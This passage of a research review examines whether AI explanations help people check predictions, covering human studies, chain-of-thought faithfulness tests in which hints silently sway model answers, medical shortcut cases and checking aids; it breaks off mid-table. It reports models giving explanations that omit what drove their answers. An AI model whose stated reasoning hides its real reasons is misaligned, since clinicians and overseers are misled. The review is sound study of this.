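Fok and Weld add that some predictions can't be fully verified. Nobody can tell from a prisoner's file whether the person will commit another crime, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. By the same logic, a clinician can check the reasons behind a prediction that a patient will develop diabetes within ten years, but can't know at the time whether the prediction is right. In such cases, an explanation can at most expose a serious mistake in the reasoning.

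Partial verification can still be useful, however. Fok and Weld suggest that a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would probably still help, because the person would have only a short stretch left to find.

### Five kinds of output for the same exam problems

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't verify an answer themselves. Each participant judged eight answers to engineering exam problems, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

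The table below lists the five conditions, each with 25 people. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries of R1's reasoning traces. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations, which argued only for the answer, and the two-sided explanations, which argued for and against it.

The paper reports what share of right answers people accepted (recall) and what share of the answers they accepted were right (precision). Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

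wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the reasoning trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 8 points | 0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 13 points | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 17 points | 0.46 |
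| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 21 points | 0.54 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 21 points | 0.57 |

Elsewhere the paper gives acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the table by no more than about a point and a half.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for the trace don't fit this conclusion. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. If it had merely persuaded people, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% for the answer alone.

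The one-sided explanation fits their description somewhat better, because it increased acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. But it increased acceptance of right answers by 14 points, so it may also have been slightly informative.

The paper's significance tests compare every other condition with the two-sided explanation, but never the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation suggests that the trace widened the difference in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to +32. The experiment therefore leaves open whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

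The evidence for the two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against, isn't much stronger. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and questions, the odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017).

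But the paper also gives a simpler estimate of the two-sided explanation's advantage in accuracy over the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to +17.0 points. The regression's interval is too narrow for about 190 judgements per condition, so the simpler estimate is probably a better guide to the uncertainty. The regression found no significant difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation in accuracy or in how often people accepted right or wrong answers.

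Everyone got the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random for each person. They point out that differences between conditions on the shared problems can't come from some groups having harder questions. But they report results only for all eight problems together, so some of the differences in the table could come from the randomly drawn ones.

The trace and the two-sided explanation might suit different uses even if they were equally informative. People who saw the two-sided explanation were about as willing to accept an answer as people who saw only the answer (c was about −0.2 in both groups), while people who saw the trace were more willing (about −0.4). The two-sided explanation is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in diagnosis.

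The paper's example of a two-sided explanation suggests how such explanations may work. R1 had solved an integral correctly, so when V3 had to argue that the answer might be wrong, it could only list mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. When R1 was wrong, V3 may sometimes have found an actual mistake, and readers may have noticed that the objections were more specific. Palod and colleagues didn't test this.

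### Feeling helped

After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who saw reasoning traces accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't.

Based on the paper's accuracy figures, the answer was right about 55% of the time when people found the trace helpful, compared with 44% when they didn't. Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore closely tied to whether people accepted the answer, but only loosely to whether it was correct. This is what we would expect if readers mistook a clear argument for a correct one. But people rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

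People found the one-sided explanations helpful most often (83%) and the traces least often (56.5%), although they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanations.

### What domain knowledge should change

Domain knowledge makes many checks quicker, such as judging a lipase value, so it should make people less likely to skip them to save effort. But experts wait just as long as anyone else for the laboratory results to open, and when a model is nearly always right, they too can reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the time.

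Length and fluency should also influence experts less, because they can judge what the text says instead of relying on how it sounds. Yet the experienced quiz players still seem to have chosen explanations partly for their quotations. The questions were deliberately difficult, though, and the players' own first answers were right only 43% of the time, so they often lacked the knowledge to judge the content.

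Palod and colleagues asked participants before each answer whether they could solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

| What people saw | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
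| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without any explanation, presumably because they compared the model's answer with their own. Everyone else did better with any kind of explanation than with none. This suggests that knowledge can replace an explanation, but doesn't show that knowledge makes people better at reading one. The percentages in the first column are also very uncertain, since some may come from as few as 11 or 13 judgements.

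Knowledge should offer less protection against considering only what an explanation mentions. Experts know more alternative diagnoses, but this helps only if the right one comes to mind while they are reading an argument for another. Gor and colleagues report that the stronger quiz teams were particularly likely to keep a wrong answer when an AI system agreed with it, and attribute this to overconfidence.

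## Does the explanation show how the model reached its prediction?

An explanation does not reliably show how the model reached its prediction. In tests where a misleading hint changed a model's answer, the explanation mentioned the hint anywhere from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, the hint and how the researchers counted mentions. This is a bigger problem for someone looking for a systematic fault in the model than for a clinician with one patient, who can check the stated reasons against the record whether or not they are the model's real ones.

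### Arguments and reports

An explanation can be an argument that a prediction is right, or a report of how the model reached it. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a mole and correctly predicts melanoma, but only because of a purple ink mark on the skin beside it. Dermatologists often mark lesions this way before a biopsy, so a model can learn to associate the ink with cancer. The model writes that the two halves of the mole don't match, the border is ragged and the colour varies. The mole does have these features, which are standard warning signs of melanoma. A dermatologist can check the explanation against the photograph and find it a sound argument for melanoma, but it is a false report of how the model reached its prediction, because the model relied on the ink.

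If the model writes that it predicted melanoma because of the ink, its explanation is faithful but gives a bad reason for a correct answer. The explanation hardly helps a dermatologist decide about this mole, but it does show that the model may miss unmarked melanomas and mistake harmless moles marked with ink for melanomas.

The experts who found flawed reasons given for correct diagnoses were judging whether the explanations were sound arguments. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which reviews the scoring schemes for such work, identifies their clearest gap as faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

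In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning, the explanation must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is odd, as they partly acknowledge, because a model can reason badly. The explanation that mentions the ink would fail this condition, even though it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction.

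### Does the explanation mention a hint?

Researchers can't directly observe a model's reasons for an answer, so they create situations in which they know one of them. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention the hint.

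Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, the right answer to every example in the prompt was in the same position. The models often chose that position for the next question too, and wrote detailed reasons without mentioning the pattern. Across a set of tasks, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

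Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but the rates vary widely. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose developers publish the weights and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Users may learn less from what they see than these figures suggest. In a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in the trace.

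Models also follow hints on medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a line saying that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

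That hint was unusually blunt, but a patient's record can contain something similar, such as a referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. If a model predicts pancreatitis because the referral letter mentions it, but the explanation lists only symptoms and test results, a clinician may mistake the prediction for an independent second opinion.

### What counts as a mention?

The rates also depend on the method for deciding whether an explanation mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first was a keyword search. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the explanation treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of explanations each method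 counted as faithful.

| Model | Keyword search | Keyword search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the panel method, but seventh under Sonnet's judgements. The range of 39.7% to 89.9% in *Lie to Me* also comes from Sonnet's judgements.

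The methods' results differed most for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. An explanation might mention that a professor suggested B and then state that careful analysis also leads to B. The keyword search counts this as faithful, while Sonnet tends not to, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But the explanation is probably false as an account of how the model reached B, since the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint. The keyword search is a better measure of whether the text at least mentions the hint.

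### Does the answer change when the reasons do?

Other tests remove or alter a reason and check whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the facial features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Bolla and colleagues therefore call the facial features a post-hoc rationalisation.

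A finding can support a diagnosis without being necessary for it, so an unchanged answer after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted finding had no effect on the original prediction. Most clinicians would diagnose pancreatitis in a patient with typical pain, gallstones and a lipase fourteen times the upper limit of normal. They would make the same diagnosis without the gallstones, but the gallstones are still one of their reasons. Deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% and 21.2%), perhaps because the model was nearly undecided in more of the cases it got wrong and could switch after almost any edit.

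The test also counts answer changes that happen at random. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question. Deletions changed its answer 28% of the time, so many of those changes may have had nothing to do with what the researchers deleted. Afolabi and colleagues masked the evidence quoted in each reasoning step and found that this changed the answer for about 10% of the steps. The same objection about necessity applies to their result.

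Editing the reasoning itself is a better test of whether the model needs it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short, deleted steps or swapped key words, and had 14 models continue from the altered text. Accuracy barely changed in most of the models. Nine of the models also answered questions without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as it did with reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that these models didn't need the reasoning to answer exam questions, although most of them were small and several generations old.

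The same researchers changed clinical details in the questions. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form. Across 11 models, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning didn't mention the change in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed a sample and found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits. The omission from the reasoning is more worrying, although an explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference. Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning that doesn't drive the answer "decorative", and point out that it may still help a reader check the answer.

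A model's written reasoning can still influence its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that two medical models had written about radiology images and changed one detail, such as "left" to "right", so that it implied a different answer. When each model continued from the altered text as if the text were its own, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the change in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. When the researchers presented the altered text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%.

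These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the other experiments. A model may be able to reach an answer without its written reasoning and still follow that reasoning when it supports a different answer.

### "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" and a reply

Barez and colleagues argue that people should test a chain of thought before treating it as an account of how a model works. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, so a text that presents a single line of reasoning will often leave out something that mattered.

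When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who examined its internal calculations found that it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, the model generated a description of adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation correctly justifies 95, and anyone can check it, but it doesn't describe how the model calculated the answer.

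Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought as a report of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them the method or a safety claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

The strongest reply is that an explanation can be informative without being complete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a model, so an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false.

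One experiment measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. Researchers took reasoning that models had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave it back to the models with the original question and no hint. The models became more likely to choose the hinted answer. This is good evidence that the reasoning was not just added to justify a finished answer. But if reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, it could mislead a clinician in the same way.

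They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations by Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. However, the result doesn't require any one explanation to be very informative. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

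1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A clinician who read only one of these explanations would miss the hint 87% of the time.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is, and that reasoning may be more faithful when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Most of the medical tests used multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer from memory, so these tests may underestimate how much a model depends on its written reasoning in a long, complicated case.

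### When a second model writes the explanation

In the skin disease experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues, GPT-4V wrote reasons for the predictions of a separate image classifier. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier reached its predictions, so it couldn't describe that process. But GPT-4V did receive the photographs, so its reasons could still be sound arguments for the predictions.

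*Ensemble Deep Learning and LLM-Assisted Reporting for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) describes a system that gives the second model even less information. That model, Llama 3 70B, receives the name of the predicted disease, a confidence score and a note of whether several classifiers agreed. The prompt asks it to describe the features visible in the image, but the model does not receive the image. It can only describe what the disease usually looks like, so if the classifiers mistake a harmless mole for a melanoma, the report will probably describe a melanoma.

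Scores for writing quality don't show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, because an invented explanation can also be coherent and readable. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (Nguezet, Fute and colleagues, 2026) used such qualities to compare language models that describe a brain tumour classifier's results.

A second model can convey something about the classifier if it receives information from inside the classifier. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) gives the language model the five features that most influenced the classifier, as estimated by a standard attribution method. *CAuSE* (2025) gives the language model the classifier's internal representation of the case, but reports that the explanations were still poorly faithful to the classifier after simple fine-tuning.

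Rio-Torto and colleagues (*WeNLEX*, 2026) argue that chest X-ray systems trained on example explanations learn to write plausible text that doesn't reflect the classifier's reasoning. Their method generates an image from each explanation and trains the system so that the classifier represents this image and the original X-ray similarly.

### Checking one case or auditing many

A clinician checking one prediction should treat the explanation as an argument for it. A ragged border on a mole is evidence of melanoma whether or not it influenced the model. But the clinician shouldn't trust the model more because the reasons are good, since a model that relied on the ink could have written the same text. Likewise, if the explanation for a prediction of pancreatitis includes the claim that the model considered and ruled out a perforated ulcer, the clinician should check the record for evidence against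 an ulcer and give no weight to the claim itself.

An auditor looking for a systematic fault needs explanations to reveal it only some of the time. Suppose explanations mention the ink in 25% of the cases where it determined the prediction. A clinician with one such case has a 25% chance of seeing the problem, while an auditor who reads the explanations for ten such cases has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. If explanations mention the ink in only 1% of these cases, the auditor's chance falls to 10%. A suspicious reason is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model is sound.

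Auditors can get stronger evidence by changing the input. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a real case of the ink problem. The researchers identified visual features that a small model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, used to classify skin lesions, including blue and purple skin markings. Adding purple dots to neutral pictures of skin affected the model's predictions. For lighter skin, the dots had an effect only when the prompt contained no worked examples, so an auditor who tested only one kind of prompt could have missed the fault.

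## Which changes to explanations or procedures improve checking?

The most promising changes give readers information that the explanation lacks, such as a link to a source or the result of a separate check. Rewording an explanation does little, and general warnings have had small or inconsistent effects. Most of this evidence comes from lay people, or from AI models that judged answers in place of people. One trial with physicians had a positive result, but its main figure averages the results for correct and incorrect advice together.

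### Do better models solve the problem?

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but readers may find the remaining ones harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues compared justifications by seven models on maths and general-knowledge questions. As raters, three small AI models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged whether each answer was right, once without its justification and once with it. The table gives the raters' results with justifications on school arithmetic problems. Like v_bal, the last two columns give equal weight to the answers the raters had judged correctly without the justification and to those they had misjudged.

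| Model that wrote the answers | Answers right | v_bal | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 0.76 | 60% | 92% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 78% | 0.80 | 68% | 93% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88% | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.63 | 29% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.57 | 17% | 97% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97% | 0.64 | 33% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 0.65 | 26% | 95% |

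The raters accepted nearly all right answers from every model, so the loss in checking accuracy comes entirely from wrong answers. Stronger models still leave fewer undetected errors. On these figures, raters would accept about 10 wrong answers per 100 answers from OLMo2-7B, compared with about 3 per 100 from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's figure is lower because it makes fewer mistakes, even though raters catch a much smaller share of them.

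The justifications may not be the main reason for this pattern. Strong models tend to fail on the hardest problems, which small raters may be unable to judge with any justification. The raters could also reason before judging an answer alone, but not before judging an answer with its justification, and may have missed some errors for that reason. A model that is right on 97% of 200 questions gives only about six wrong answers to study, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. The pattern also has exceptions. On competition maths, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest v_bal of all seven models.

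Zhu and colleagues also followed two of the smaller models through training, and conclude that training greatly raised accuracy but barely changed verifiability. In their detailed figures, however, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and final versions in all eight combinations of model and question set. Nearly all of the rise came from raters accepting right answers more often, while they were about as likely to reject wrong answers at the end as at the beginning.

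Preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that people prefer, seems to have made wrong answers more convincing. In all eight combinations, the share of wrong answers that raters rejected fell after this stage, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that greater fluency hid the errors. This is plausible, but the fall could also have occurred because the questions a model still gets wrong after more training are likely to be harder.

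### Can AI raters stand in for people?

To check their raters, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates. Each had passed a screening test in which they had to judge a model's solutions to six maths problems and find the faulty step in the wrong ones. Each student then judged eight answers to competition problems without justifications and eight answers to different problems with justifications. They had about three minutes for each answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

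The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. With only about 150 judgements in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of 6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for people like these, who could apparently solve most of the problems themselves. The AI raters also did well without justifications if they could reason a little first. They then judged about 85% of the answers correctly, compared with about 55% when they couldn't reason first. Adding justifications instead of reasoning also raised their accuracy to about 85%.

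Agreement between the AI raters and the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 with justifications. Zhu and colleagues consider this good enough to use AI raters in the rest of their work. However, two raters who are usually right will often agree even if they make completely different mistakes. Half of the answers were right, so unrelated mistakes would have produced a kappa of about:

agreement = (0.809 × 0.848) + (0.191 × 0.152) ≈ 0.715

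κ = (0.715 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.43

The observed value is only slightly higher, so there is little evidence that the same justifications mislead both AI raters and people, which matters most for studying persuasion. AI raters are still useful for choosing which changes to test on people, but they are a poor substitute for clinicians, who know things that aren't in the text and can look at the patient's record.

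### Adding information from outside the explanation

Zhu and colleagues first changed only the wording of the justifications, by having a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in formal language, or more briefly. On school arithmetic, all three styles lowered v_bal for all three models they tested. Results on the other questions were mixed.

They also tried hedging the answers the model was least confident in, by rewriting them to sound uncertain. This would help if models were less confident when they were wrong. But v_bal usually rose by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer often worked at least as well as hedging selected ones.

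Two methods did work. The first, *reflect-and-rephrase*, looks for disagreements between several attempts at the same question:

1. A model compares the original response with several alternative responses to the question.
2. It notes whether the final answers agree, which steps differ and which reasoning seems more reliable.
3. It rewrites the original justification to point out doubtful steps, but leaves the answer unchanged.

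The other method, *oracle-rephrase*, uses a fact-checker:

1. A model splits the justification into separate claims.
2. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify.
3. The first model rewrites the justification with a visible note beside each claim that wasn't labelled correct.

The table shows how often raters rejected wrong answers that they had accepted when they saw no justification.

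| Model that wrote the answers | School arithmetic: original | School arithmetic: reflect-and-rephrase | General knowledge: original | General knowledge: oracle-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 56% | 63% | 29% | 51% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 42% | 61% | 40% | 59% |
| OLMo2-7B | 52% | 69% | 48% | 58% |

Raters accepted about as many right answers as before, or more, so the methods improved discrimination and didn't just make raters more sceptical.

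Both methods add information missing from the original justification. Reflect-and-rephrase could expose the mistake if a model reported the woman's lipase as 840 in one attempt and as 84 in four others, but not if it misread the value every time. The method also had no consistent benefit on general-knowledge questions, perhaps because a model can repeat the same factual error in every attempt. A fact-checker with access to the record could correct the lipase even if the model misquoted it every time. But it checks only the claims in the explanation, so it wouldn't mention the ibuprofen. Another attempt by the model might mention the ibuprofen if it considered an ulcer.

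Oracle-rephrase's success is less impressive than it looks because the fact-checker was much more capable than the models it checked. Anyone with access to the better model would probably use it to make the prediction. Checking the best available model would require outside information from another source, such as the laboratory's database. Zhu and colleagues didn't test either method on people or on medical questions.

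### A colour-coded second opinion for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases. Physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations. In one group, each recommendation came with a coloured signal and a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.

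According to the trial's registry entry, the colour depended on the confidence ratings that three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. The signal was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and give a red signal.

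Physicians who saw the reminder and the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much scores changed on cases with correct advice and how much on cases with wrong advice. If the signal made no difference on cases with correct advice, it raised scores by about 15 points on those with planted errors. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, wrong advice seems to have lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per affected case, so the signal might recover around half of that loss. If the signal also made physicians doubt some correct advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger. Some of the improvement could also have come from physicians following correct advice more confidently when the signal was green.

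The signal might work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the models were checking for mistakes that ChatGPT hadn't made. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may be confident in it, and models from other companies may share the misconception. The trial also tested the reminder and the colours together. The colours are more likely to have helped physicians find the errors, because the reminder was the same for every case.

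A physician can use the signal without reading the explanation, so the signal may improve the final decision without making physicians better at judging the model's reasons. Physicians could also come to rely on a wrong green signal, as they do on a wrong prediction.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence from human participants that a change helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 adults in the United States difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the links led to real, mostly accurate web pages. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in all four formats.

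| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to the bare answer raised d′ by almost 0.5 and hardly changed the response criterion, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more sceptical overall. Adding sources to an explanation helped less, and people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

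Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source and 24.2% when they didn't. Those who opened sources may simply have been more careful. They also took longer, spending an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found the same split between people who check and people who don't. Its 199 participants could use the web and other AI systems to check a chatbot's answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, which depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer. Participants earned the same amount per question whether they were right or wrong, so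 they had little reason to make an effort. Still, the result suggests that offering a way to check isn't enough if the people who most need it don't use it.

Sources can also mislead. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often abandoned a right answer when they thought the literature supported the system's wrong one. A medical article can confirm that gallstones cause pancreatitis, but not that a particular patient has pancreatitis. The most useful source for a claim about the patient would be a link to the laboratory result.

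People were also more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent ones, and about 73% of those with no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel out the persuasive effect of having an explanation. With only three contradictory explanations, differences between the questions could also account for some of the gap.

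Highlighting contradictions might help more, as Kim and colleagues suggest. People caught most contradictions when Park and colleagues asked them to look for errors. The two studies used very different tasks, but a direct question such as "Do any of these statements conflict?" would be easy to test.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but changes when or how people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this with 199 lay people and a simulated AI system. People had to request the prediction, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In each task, they looked at a photograph of a meal and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

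When the system was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient. A careful reader could notice the ingredient in the photograph and see that it was missing from the system's list. The missing ibuprofen was a similar omission, although a photograph of a meal is much easier to search than a patient's record.

When people saw the prediction and explanation immediately, they followed 64% of the wrong predictions about which ingredient to replace in a meal. With the three slower designs, they followed 48%. The slower designs raised accuracy on these meals from 8% to 27%, which is less than half of the way to the 49% accuracy of people without any AI help.

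Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% and 57%). Since the system was right about three quarters of the meals, people must have become less accurate on those meals, by a rough calculation falling from 72% to 67%. They became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but lost almost as much accuracy by rejecting right predictions as they gained by rejecting wrong ones. They also found the slower designs more complex to use.

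*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested newer versions of this idea with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The table covers cases where their first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
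|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer and explanation | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the adoption of right advice almost as much as wrong advice. It marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, but a model's uncertainty about wording can differ from its uncertainty about the fact. Leaving the answer implicit reduced the adoption of wrong advice more selectively on these questions. But when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, it reduced their use of good advice from 91% to 67% and of bad advice from 85% to 57%. It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on their first answer.

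The reminder to verify seems to have worked best, but the evidence is weak. It was identical for every question, so it couldn't show people which advice was wrong and could only have worked by making them check more carefully. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted across the two tasks, and the reminder produced the only significant improvement (p = 0.04). It had no clear benefit in the bean task, and they acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

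### Telling people about a model's limits in advance

Telling people about a model's limits has a similar weakness. Ventura and colleagues varied what lay people learned about a skin-lesion system before they rated its predictions. One group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

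The warning had small and inconsistent effects on how closely people's ratings matched the system's performance. What people learned in advance explained about 3% of the variation in this match, while the set of 15 predictions they saw explained about 30%. It made no difference whether the examples were of confident or unconfident predictions. Participants rated the predictions but never had to accept or reject them, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed their decisions.

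Warnings might be more useful if they were more specific than "This system is sometimes wrong", which applies equally to every prediction. With a warning such as "This system can be wrong about blurred photographs", readers would know which predictions to doubt, as long as they could recognise a blurred photograph.

### Discrimination, expertise and time

The table shows the effect of each change on people's decisions, in percentage points, compared with the same prediction and explanation without the change.

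| Change | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
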